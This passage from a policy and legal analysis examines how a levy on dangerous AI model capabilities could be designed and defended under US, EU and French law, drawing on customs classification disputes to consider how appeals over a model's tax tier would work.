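By these tests, a developer must be able to pay the levy and lawfully keep its model on the market. A $200 million charge on a company with tens of billions in revenue would probably meet this requirement. The premiums Soares proposed, which he expected to make reckless development unaffordable, would not. A tax on top-tier models would also fail to meet it if the law banned those models.

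The charge might survive even if the government lost this argument. The child labour tax failed partly because the Court thought Congress had no power to regulate factory work directly, a view it abandoned in 1941. Congress can now regulate products sold across state lines, including frontier models, and can punish companies that break the rules. But a company facing punishment has stronger legal protections than one facing a tax. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people are entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine them for fraud. A developer could also ask for one if a court regarded the charge as a fine, whereas the government has traditionally been able to assess taxes without a jury.

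Calling the charge a fee would limit its size. In the early 1970s the Federal Communications Commission charged cable television companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them, under a general law that let agencies charge for their services. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court interpreted that law narrowly. An agency could charge a company for a benefit the company received, such as a licence, but not for the public's benefit from regulation. Charging for the public's benefit would be taxation, and the Court would not assume that Congress had given an agency the power to tax.

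An agency with only this general authority might be able to charge a developer for a test the developer had requested. A fee of $3 million per model, the figure assumed earlier, would pay for the testers. The same authority could not justify a $200 million charge based on harm to other people.

### What the tax falls on

The US Constitution also limits what Congress can tax and how. A "direct" tax, such as one on owning land, must be divided among the states by population. If a court decided that a levy on each model a company owned was a direct tax on property, California would have to supply only about 12% of the revenue, matching its share of the country's population, even if nearly all the taxable models were there. The other states would have to supply the rest, including those with no frontier developer.

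Congress can avoid this problem by taxing an activity, such as releasing a model, running it for customers or using it inside the company for more than 30 days. The firearms tax, for example, applied to doing business as a dealer. A tax on an activity only has to follow the same rules throughout the country.

The Constitution also forbids Congress to tax exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo as it applied to exports. The government called the charge a user fee, but the value of a ship's cargo is not a reliable measure of how much the ship uses a harbour. The ban covers exported "articles", and it is unclear whether that includes answers an American server sends to a customer in France. A fixed yearly charge for operating a model would be less vulnerable to a challenge under the ban than a tax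 on each foreign customer's use.

Developers might also argue that the levy taxes speech, especially if they publish their models' weights. Minnesota once taxed newspapers' paper and ink but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so in 1974 only 11 publishers paid. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in 1983, partly because it singled out a few members of the press. A capability levy would also single out a few companies. The government would reply that it is taxing what a model enables people to do, not the views it expresses. Courts have not settled how far model weights count as speech, so a challenge on these grounds is a real risk, though probably a smaller one for models that stay on the developer's servers.

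### How much Congress can leave to an agency

The Supreme Court has long let Congress give officials some control over tax rates. A 1922 law allowed the president to raise or lower an import duty by up to half to equalise the costs of making a product at home and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from 4 to 6 cents a pound, and an importer sued. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

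A levy could work in much the same way, with the agency estimating a model's expected harm instead of a foreign factory's costs. Estimates of harm are far less certain, but *Hampton* at least shows that the rate can depend on something an official has to investigate.

*Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989) concerned safety fees on pipelines. Congress had told the Transportation Department to base each company's fee on its pipeline mileage, the volume it carried, its revenue or some combination of these. The total could not exceed 105% of what Congress had set aside for the safety programme that year. A pipeline company argued that Congress must give more precise instructions when it delegates the power to tax. The Court unanimously disagreed, explaining that *National Cable* requires only that Congress make clear that it means to delegate the power.

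The newest case on this point is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies must pay a share of their revenue from interstate and international calls into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The FCC resets the share every quarter, and in mid-2025 it was about 36%. Congress has set no rate or ceiling, but it has told the FCC to collect what is "sufficient" for the fund's purposes. The Court held, six to three, that this was enough guidance because "sufficient" rules out collecting too much as well as too little.

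That reasoning fits a charge that pays for a defined programme better than it fits a corrective tax. The FCC can set its charge by adding up the subsidies and dividing by the phone companies' revenue, but an agency taxing the risk of a pandemic has no budget to work from. Congress could instead tell the agency to match the levy to the expected yearly harm to other people. That principle is clear in theory, but two careful assessors applying it might differ fourfold, as in the earlier calculation of residual risk. A ceiling would limit how much the levy could vary with the choice of assessor.

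There is also a legal reason for a ceiling. The three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* objected that Congress had limited neither the rate nor the total. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Barrett, who were in the majority, have since also shown concern about open-ended power over taxes, in a case about President Trump's tariffs.

The president had imposed those tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets him "regulate" imports. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026) that the law does not authorise tariffs. Six justices agreed that a power to regulate something does not include a power to tax it. The government conceded, for instance, that the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate trading in securities but cannot tax it. Roberts added, in a passage that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined, that when Congress does delegate power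 over tariffs, it uses explicit words and sets strict limits. One law caps the president's import surcharge at 15% and 150 days, and another requires an investigation and public hearings before tariffs are imposed.

The ruling interprets one statute, so it does not stop Congress from creating a capability levy. But under the ruling, a future AI regulator could not create one using a general power to regulate dangerous models. None of the AI bills before Congress contains such a tax, so none would authorize one. The speed of the tariff changes also troubled Roberts. The president had raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125% within days. Resetting a levy's tier boundaries every six months by a published formula would be much easier to defend.

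*Consumers' Research* also bears on private auditors. A private company calculates how much the phone fund needs, but the Court found that it only advises the FCC, which makes the final decision. A private auditor's score should likewise be a recommendation that the agency can reject. The agency should also formally adopt each new version of a test. Otherwise, a company could change developers' taxes by updating its benchmark.

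### Passing a levy with 51 votes

Most US laws need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax can instead pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, and they consider this a significant advantage of taxing AI over regulating it. The pipeline fees in *Skinner* came from a reconciliation law.

A closer precedent is the methane charge in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Congress set the level of emissions above which large oil and gas facilities would pay, and a rate that was to rise from $900 a tonne of methane for 2024 to $1,500 from 2026. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to improve the way companies measured their emissions. Congress could similarly set the rate and threshold for a levy on AI models and let experts decide how to measure dangerous capability.

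The methane charge also shows how easily a later majority can undo such a law. In 2025, before any payment was due, a Republican Congress cancelled the agency's rule for collecting the charge. It then used reconciliation to postpone the charge itself until 2034.

Reconciliation is also a poor way to pass the non-tax rules that would accompany the tax. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, each provision must affect spending or revenue, and the effect can't be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. In 2025, for example, Republicans tried to use reconciliation to end the registration of silencers and short-barrelled guns under the 1934 firearms tax law. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that this broke the rule, so Congress kept the registration and cut the tax on transferring these items to zero. Gun groups then sued, arguing that the registration no longer had any basis without a tax.

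There is a good argument that a requirement to let assessors test a model is part of the tax, since the government can't calculate the bill without the test. A requirement to install certain safeguards would probably not survive the Byrd rule. If the testing requirement also looked doubtful, Congress could tax every large model at the top rate unless its developer chose to have it tested. This rule would set the amount of tax rather than require testing, but it would still give developers a strong reason to have their models tested.

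Opponents might still argue that the revenue was incidental, and their objection would be stronger if the government's own forecast showed most developers removing dangerous abilities to escape the tax. The Constitution is less demanding. The Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on gun dealers that only 27 dealers had paid in 1934.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

In the EU, whether a charge counts as a tax or a fee can decide whether it passes. The EU's treaties generally require all 27 governments to agree on a tax, but not on a fee that covers the cost of supervision. A proposed carbon tax failed in the 1990s because it needed unanimity, and the EU turned to tradable emission permits, which it could adopt by majority. If one government objected to a capability levy, a permit scheme like Christoph's, with its risk multiplier, might be the only version the EU could pass.

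The EU already charges such a fee to very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Euronews (2025) reports that the fee applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and cannot exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was added to these services as a search engine in August 2026. So at least one major AI product is now subject to a compulsory EU charge, though the charge is based on its number of users rather than its dangers. Because of the profit cap, a developer that made a loss would owe nothing.

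The European Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides the bill among the services in proportion to their users. This requires counting users consistently. Suppose two services each have 100 million users and share a bill of €10 million. If one leaves out people who don't log in and reports only 50 million, its share falls from €5 million to about €3.3 million, and the other service pays the difference.

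The European Commission's *Detailed methodologies and procedures regarding the supervisory fees* records that several respondents to the consultation on its draft rules raised the problem of inconsistent counting methods. CCIA Europe (2023), which represents technology companies, warned that user counts would be less precise than the draft assumed. The final rules provided only that the Commission could use the companies' own figures, ask them for more information or rely on anything else available to it.

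When calculating the first fees in 2023, the Commission found that it could not reliably compare the companies' figures. So it wrote a common method that used data from the market research firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each company's bill, and Meta and TikTok sued.

On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled TikTok's bill in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) because the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The judges accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, and that it had good reason to. But the DSA requires the detailed method for setting fees to be in a "delegated act", a general rule on which the Commission must consult national experts and which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. TikTok's bill was an "implementing act", which gets less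 scrutiny. The court considered the way of counting users an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in the delegated act.

The Commission made two objections that a levy's assessors would probably make too. It argued that a detailed rule might need updating every year as better ways of estimating users appeared. The judges replied that the DSA already provides for such changes through delegated acts. The Commission also wanted to protect confidential business data, but the judges noted that the method it had attached to the bills contained none.

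Meta won on the same grounds, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the two cases. Neither company got its money back immediately. Because the court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, it left the annulled decisions in force until the Commission replaces them, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final. The fees are small for such companies. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected a fee of €11 million for 2024.

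The Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* records, and it also appealed in TikTok's. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven cases over the Digital Services Act supervisory fees that were pending at the end of March, including those two appeals. Google, Amazon and Zalando have also challenged the fees. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the companies also object to the use of group-wide profits. Still, every provider paid its 2025 fee on time, for a total of €54.8 million.

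If companies this rich will litigate for years over €11 million, they would certainly litigate over $200 million. In a capability levy, the test method would take the place of the method for counting users. It would specify how many tasks to run, how many attempts to allow at each, how much effort to put into elicitation and how to combine the scores. An EU agency that first explained these choices in a developer's tax bill would repeat the Commission's mistake.

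The DSA fee is a weaker guide to the size of a levy, because it only recovers costs. In 2025 the Commission forecast costs of €58.2 million for the supervision that fees pay for, but spent €42.6 million. It must take the surplus of nearly €15.7 million into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. A corrective tax has to stay high for as long as the harm does, even if the government has no use for the money.

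### France's test of whether a tax fits its aim

National governments in the EU can create their own taxes, but some face stricter constitutional rules than the US Congress does. Article 34 of the French constitution, for example, requires parliament to set the rules on a tax's base, rate and collection. A law that told an agency to tax dangerous models at whatever rate it thought right would clearly violate this requirement.

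France leaves officials some room to set tax rates. In 1982 its Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, decided that the regional water agencies' charges counted as taxes. Several of these charges are on measured pollution. A 2006 law therefore set each charge's base and maximum rate, and let the agencies choose rates below the maximum. This is a useful model for a levy on AI capability, though a kilogram of pollutant is a much clearer tax base than a hacking score. Parliament would have to describe the score in enough detail for the agency to measure the base rather than choose it.

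The Council also asks whether a tax treats people equally in light of its stated aim. In 2000 it struck down a tax meant to fight climate change, which applied to businesses' use of electricity and fossil fuels. Because of how the tax was calculated, a company could pay more than another that emitted more carbon dioxide. It also covered electricity, although most French electricity is nuclear and causes few emissions.

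In December 2009 the Council struck down a carbon tax of €17 a tonne. The base was right this time, but the exemptions were too wide. They would have left 93% of industry's carbon dioxide emissions untaxed, excluding those from motor fuel, and the tax would have covered less than half of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Many of the exempt factories were in the EU's permit scheme, but they still got their permits free.

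A tax whose base follows the risk would fare better under these rulings. A French tax on training compute whose stated purpose was to reduce the danger from AI would resemble the tax of 2000, because a developer could pay more than a rival with a more dangerous model. The Council expects objective criteria with a rational link to the law's purpose, though not perfect measurement. American courts require much less, and they would probably uphold even a compute tax that tracked danger poorly.

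A capability levy could also fail the French test if its stated aim didn't match its tax base. In the hypothetical at the start of this reference, Model B was three times as successful as Model A at dangerous tasks with its safeguards off, but Model A was expected to do five times as much harm. A tax on raw hazardous capability would charge B's developer more. That developer would have a strong complaint if the law's stated aim was to make developers pay for expected harm. The same tax would be easier to defend if the aim was to discourage developers from building dangerous abilities that someone might steal.

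Exemptions would need as much care. An exemption for cheap copies of top-tier models, or for models used only inside a company, could fail for the same reason as the 2009 tax.

### What the statute would have to fix

A levy that took all these cases into account would divide the decisions roughly as follows. The middle column corresponds to a federal regulation in the United States and a delegated act in the EU.

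| Matter | The statute | A public rule by the agency | The testers, for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | A closed list, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Which skills count towards each harm | Which tasks to use |
| Taxable activity | Releasing, operating or internally using a model | What counts as a new model | Whether an upgrade is big enough to retest |
| Tiers | Their number and the expected harm that defines each one | The test scores that match each tier | The model's score |
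| Rates | An amount or a narrow range for each tier | The exact rate within the range | Nothing |
| Ceiling | The most a developer can owe for one model in a year | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exemptions | All of them | How to prove eligibility | Nothing |
| Test method | Basic requirements, such as strong elicitation and unseen tasks | Number of tasks and attempts, and how to combine scores | Prompts, tools and extra training |
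| Untested models | The tier the law presumes | What evidence can change it | How strong the evidence is |

The rates might be set as a range with a ceiling, such as "for a tier 3 model, between $150 million and $250 million a year, as the agency determines from the expected harm to others". The agency would still have a real decision to make, but a bad estimate could cost a developer at most $100 million a year.

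Speed becomes a problem in the middle column. In the EU, the Parliament and the governments usually have two or three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by the same amount, so a new act every six months is hardly practical. The agency could instead set out in the rule how to use reference models to match old scores to new ones. The boundaries could then change without a new rule. The General Court asked for "sufficiently detailed elements" of the method, which probably leaves room for this, though no court has tested it. The agency could also keep the tasks secret and state only their number, kind and difficulty in the rule.

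If models developed a dangerous ability that nobody had anticipated, the closed list of harms would prevent the agency from taxing it until the legislature acted. A catch-all for "other catastrophic harms" would be quicker, but it would let the agency decide what to tax. France would probably not allow that, and it would invite a legal challenge in the United States. Under the closed list, the agency could still start testing for the new danger at once and publish its findings, and the legislature could commit to voting within, say, 90 days.

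## How disputes over a model's tier would be decided

Developers would argue about which tier their models belong in, however well a legislature drafted the levy. Customs courts have long decided similar disputes, because the duty on an import depends on its legal category. Three cases about import duty and one about British sales tax give some idea of how judges would handle the levy.

### Mutants, a console, vans and crisps

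In 1994 the American company Toy Biz imported plastic figures of the X-Men and other Marvel characters from China. Customs officials charged 12%, the rate for dolls, while Toy Biz argued for 6.8%, the rate for toys representing animals or non-human creatures. An older tariff had covered "dolls", which courts had interpreted to include G.I. Joe, but the newer tariff covered dolls "representing only human beings".

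In *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003), Judge Judith Barzilay held that a doll must represent a human being, not merely resemble one. A single non-human feature, such as Wolverine's claws, disqualified a figure. Longshot looks like a young man with long blond hair, but his packaging described extraordinary powers. The judge also gave weight to the company's marketing of the figures as mutants, but said a manufacturer can't avoid the duty on dolls just by calling a toy non-human. Toy Biz won, and Kidscreen's *U.S. judge rules that Marvel mutants are not human* (2003) reported that it would get money back.

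Sony's dispute over the PlayStation 2 was about what a device can do. When the machine went on sale in 2000, the EU charged no duty on computers but 2.2% on games consoles, or about £6.60 per PlayStation 2, according to Pinsent Masons' *PlayStation 2 is a games console not a PC*. Sony argued that the machine was a computer because its owner could program it. British customs officials disagreed. In 2001 an EU committee accepted that owners could write programs for it in a version of BASIC, but still classified it as a console because playing games gave it its "essential character".

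In 2003 an EU court annulled that decision because the rule behind it does not let officials identify a product's essential character by its function. The court still accepted that the machine could count as a console, and a British tribunal decided in 2004 that it was one. In *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd v Revenue and Customs* (2006), Sony tried to rely on an earlier official ruling in its favour, which the authorities had revoked, but it lost the case and its claim to about €50 million.

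The United States charges a 25% tariff on cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles. Ford built its Transit Connect vans in Turkey with a second row of seats, and contractors removed the seats before the vans left the American port. Customs found that this took less than a minute. In 2017, the trial court judged the vans by their condition on arrival and accepted that they were passenger vehicles. An appeals court reversed that decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). Classification depended on whether a vehicle was "principally designed" to carry people, so Ford's intentions mattered. Ford's brochures advertised these models as cargo vans, and before building the vans, Ford had arranged to discard every rear seat.

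In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle claims that it had misclassified and undervalued vehicles imported between 2009 and 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*. Ford did not admit liability. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) puts the unpaid duty at about $183 million and the penalties at just over $181 million. Under the formula for fines given earlier, a penalty about equal to the unpaid tax deters a company only if it thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being caught.

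The British case concerned Pringles. Most food in Britain is free of value-added tax (VAT), but potato crisps, and similar products "made from the potato", are taxed at the standard rate, then 17.5%. Pringles are about 40% potato. A tribunal decided that this was enough to make them taxable, the High Court disagreed, and the Court of Appeal restored the tribunal's decision in 2009. The barrister Laura Elizabeth John (2009) explains in *Revenue and Customs Comrs v Procter & Gamble* that the law sets no minimum share of potato and the judges refused to set one. The decision cost the manufacturer, Procter & Gamble, about £100 million for past sales and £20 million a year afterwards.

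### Which of these tests would suit a levy

American customs law judges goods in their condition as imported, a principle the Supreme Court endorsed in 1912. A tax on AI models needs a similar rule so that everyone in a dispute is arguing about the same version of a model. But under that rule alone, a developer could train away its model's hacking ability, submit the model for testing and restore the ability the next day. Ford did something similar when it imported vans with rear seats to qualify for a lower tariff, then removed the seats after the vans cleared customs.

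The appeals court dealt with this by examining Ford's contracts, brochures and engineering decisions to determine its intentions. A levy could rely on facts that are easier to check, such as whether customers use the version that was assessed and how easily the assessor can restore the missing ability. Developers could still redesign their models to pay less, just as customs law allowed camera makers to lower their duty by stopping recordings just short of 30 minutes. The appeals court did not settle how to distinguish legitimate design from disguise.

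"Essential character" would be a poor test for AI. The PlayStation 2 wasn't classed as a computer, even though it could do some of a computer's work. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose model would never count as dangerous, because helping with biological weapons would be a tiny part of what it does. A levy on raw hazardous capability would work more like the test in *Toy Biz*, where one feature could decide the category.

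Customs law also sorts some goods by their principal use, which judges infer from evidence such as advertising and what buyers expect. That test would not work for raw capability, since most people use even a dangerous model harmlessly. It could help with a charge on access, where the assessor has to decide whether a customer is really a defender. Advertising would still be useful evidence of capability. A developer that had promoted its model to security firms as very good at writing exploits would struggle to persuade a tribunal that the model was mediocre at hacking.

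The Pringles approach would define a tier in words, such as "substantial help to an attacker", and let a tribunal weigh everything relevant. HMRC's *VFOOD6260*, a page from the UK tax authority's manual, lists the factors that led to Jaffa Cakes being classed as cakes instead of biscuits, including that they go hard when stale. Developers could not aim just below such an inexact boundary, but they also could not predict their tax, and the authorities might change their minds. British officials treated Jaffa Cakes as cakes from the start of VAT, later decided they were biscuits, and then lost in the tribunal. With $180 million between tiers, a numerical boundary seems better, even though it encourages gaming.

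### Rulings, protests and courts

An importer can often ask for a ruling before shipping. At the time of Sony's dispute, an EU ruling was valid for six years and bound customs officials in every member state, but it gave Sony little certainty. British officials ruled in October 2000 that the PlayStation 2 was a console. In June 2001 they reclassified it as a computer, warning in the same letter that they would soon have to revoke the new ruling, and they revoked it the following month.

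An advance ruling on an AI model should apply to one stored version and last perhaps a year, even if the test changes in the meantime. New evidence that the developer had misled the assessor would cancel the ruling. Under the Ford settlement, the company has to request advance rulings for five years on certain vehicles that it had not previously imported. A levy could require the same of a developer that had submitted a weakened model.

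An American importer that disagrees with its bill now has 180 days to file a protest with Customs, which normally has up to two years to decide. If Customs denies the protest, the importer has another 180 days to sue in the Court of International Trade. The court hears the evidence afresh instead of only reviewing the agency's file. It presumes that Customs got the facts right until the importer proves otherwise, but Barzilay notes that this presumption does not apply to questions of law.

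Two Supreme Court decisions have reduced the weight that judges give to agencies' legal views. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), a dispute over whether day planners were diaries, the Court held that an ordinary customs ruling deserves only as much respect as its reasoning justifies. For some more formal agency decisions, judges still had to accept any reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that requirement. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they must respect a choice by Congress to leave a matter to an agency.

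British courts defer more to specialists. In the Pringles case, the Court of Appeal said it would overturn the tribunal's classification only if no reasonable tribunal could have reached it.

Both American rulings would matter less for a levy than for customs, because the typical dispute would be about facts rather than the meaning of a legal term. Toy Biz and Customs agreed that Wolverine had claws but disagreed about what "representing only human beings" meant. Ford's case stalled for a time over facts about the rear seat, as the U.S. Court of International Trade recorded, but by the appeal the two sides no longer disputed the main facts. In a dispute over a model's tier, both sides would know that the boundary was 70 and would argue about whether the model really scored 71. *Loper Bright* would matter mainly for terms the statute left unclear, such as what counts as a new model.

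Judges are also poorly equipped to measure an AI model. Barzilay had samples of the toys in front of her. Taxation's *Is it a cake?* (2014) reports that a British tribunal received a plate of cakes to compare, and PQ Magazine reports that another held a taste test of flapjacks and brownies. But a dangerous-capability evaluation needs specialist staff, secure computers and perhaps several weeks. A levy would therefore work better under the British arrangement, in which a specialist tribunal finds the facts and higher courts mostly correct errors of law.

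### An appeal by Cedar

Suppose Cedar, a developer in the invented three-tier schedule, owes $200 million because its model succeeded on 71 of 100 hacking tasks. Cedar thinks the model belongs in tier 2, where it would owe $20 million, so it appeals to a tribunal of one judge and two technical experts.

Cedar's strongest evidence would be a specific mistake in the test. Suppose the automatic grader recorded three successes when the model had only crashed the target program instead of taking control of it. If the tribunal drops those tasks, the score is 68 out of 97, or 70.1%, and Cedar still owes $200 million. If it counts them as failures, the score is 68% and Cedar owes $20 million. The agency should have decided how to treat misgraded tasks before testing any models.

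Cedar also reports that its own tests gave the model a score of only 62. This deserves little weight, because Cedar may not have tried hard to elicit the model's abilities. Cedar would do better to argue that the assessor's tools, rather than the model, did some of the hacking.

Finally, Cedar says that its rival Birch is in tier 2 with a model that Cedar believes is better at hacking. The tribunal should allow comparisons between AI models, even though HMRC treats the tax on competing products as irrelevant when it classifies food. HMRC's rule is sensible for cakes, since a mistake about one company's cake shouldn't spread to another's, but comparisons between AI models can be more reliable than any one model's score. To keep Birch's results confidential, the testers could compare Cedar's model with retired reference models.

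Now suppose the tribunal finds nothing wrong with the grading and orders 300 new tasks, to count alongside the original 100. Neither Cedar nor the original assessor should choose the team that runs them. If the US government's testing centre ran the first test, the second team should probably come from outside government, because the centre has ties to the White House. The new team should use the tools available in the disputed tax year, because testing with better, later tools would measure a different danger.

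If the model's true ability is 66%, Cedar has about a 90% chance of scoring below 70% on the 400 tasks combined. But if the model's true ability is 71%, meaning the original tier was right, Cedar still has a 28% chance of avoiding tier 3, which is worth about $51 million. If Cedar had to pay $3 million for the retest, appealing would be worthwhile with any chance of success above 1.7%.

Almost every developer just above a boundary would therefore appeal, and none just below one would, so appeals would correct the errors that cost developers money but not those that cost the government money. The agency should have the same right to demand more tasks for a model that scored 69. It would be simpler still to give every model near a boundary extra tasks from the start, as suggested earlier, which would also remove the reason for many appeals.

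Cedar should pay the undisputed $20 million at once. In American customs cases, an importer generally has to pay the disputed amount too before it can sue, and it gets a refund with interest if it wins, as Chief Judge Gregory Carman (2003) ordered in a dispute over bags. Procter & Gamble also paid VAT on Pringles during its appeals, according to TaxationWeb's *Pringles lose at appeal court*. If Cedar could wait to pay without owing interest, and earned 7% a year on its money, a delay of eight and a half years would cut the real cost of the disputed $180 million to about $101 million. But paying first could bankrupt a small developer with a good case, so the law should let it offer a bank guarantee instead.

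### Contesting a secret test

Cedar can't easily find mistakes in tasks it has never seen. But once an agency publishes a test, developers can train their models to fail it. If the published tasks are realistic, attackers could also learn from them, a problem that never arose with toys or vans.

The US government already uses secret tests to sort AI models, though no tax depends on the result. The classified benchmarks in the June executive order test cyber abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. They help decide which models are "covered frontier models". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. Sources told Axios that a covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities, but that the framework does not clearly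 define them (*Scoop*, 2026).

The White House planned to give details of its AI evaluation framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). After CBS News reported on the unpublished framework in September, the government released 132 pages of records to a non-profit that had sued for them, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In early November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

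This secrecy is easier to defend in a voluntary scheme, which a company can refuse to join, than in a compulsory tax. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms and let it reply, but that the company had no right to see the classified evidence. If the same approach applied to the tax, an agency that classified every test task might owe developers very little explanation, so Congress should give developers a clearer right to contest the results.

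The agency could publish its scoring method and retired tasks, and keep its current tasks secret. An independent expert acting for Cedar could then inspect the secret tasks and recordings of what the model did. The expert could tell the tribunal that the grader had made three mistakes without telling Cedar which tasks were involved. Courts already handle trade secrets in similar ways, and the trial judge in Ford's case worked from confidential versions of the two sides' filings. The expert would have to avoid working on model training for developers for a year or two afterwards. The main drawback is that Cedar's engineers, who know the model best, could not help look for mistakes.

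Every inspection also risks leaking the tasks. If the agency had 2,000 tasks and retired any that an outsider had seen, five appeals over 400 different tasks each would use them all. Inspecting only a random sample in each appeal would preserve more of them. If 10% of the tasks were faulty, a sample of 25 would contain at least one faulty task about 93% of the time, and the tribunal could then order a fuller inspection.

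### Litigation and the pace of AI

Disputes over an AI model's tier would have to be decided much faster than customs disputes are. METR estimated in November that models' time horizons on software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how many times they would double during each dispute at that pace.

| Dispute | Period | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Men figures | First protest, June 1994, to judgment, January 2003 | 8.5 years | 28 |
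| PlayStation 2 | Request for a ruling, August 2000, to final judgment, June 2006 | 5.8 years | 19 |
| Ford vans | Shipment, December 2011, to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case, June 2020 | 8.5 years | 28 |
| Pringles | Tribunal decision, June 2007, to final judgment, May 2009 | 1.9 years | 6 |

*HQ 957603* (1995) shows that Customs took roughly 12 to 16 months just to decide the protests over the X-Men figures. In a year at the current pace, AI models' time horizons would increase tenfold. Nobody should expect that pace to last for 28 doublings, which would multiply time horizons by more than 200 million.

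A late judgment could still be accurate, since a stored model doesn't become more capable during an appeal, but it would be much less useful. By the time Barzilay ruled, all toys entered the United States duty-free, and she remarked that the case might never matter for future imports. The EU had also abolished the duty on consoles before Sony finally lost. In AI, both the model and the test that placed it in a tier would probably be obsolete long before a case like Ford's ended.

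A refund years later would repay Cedar but would not undo the effects of the wrong tax. Within a few months of getting the bill, Cedar decides whether to release its model, restrict it or remove an ability, and customers may have left by the time it wins. The law could limit the dispute to three months by giving Cedar 30 days to appeal, the new testers 45 days to finish and the tribunal 15 days to decide. At the current pace, the time horizons of the best models would still grow by almost 80% in that time.
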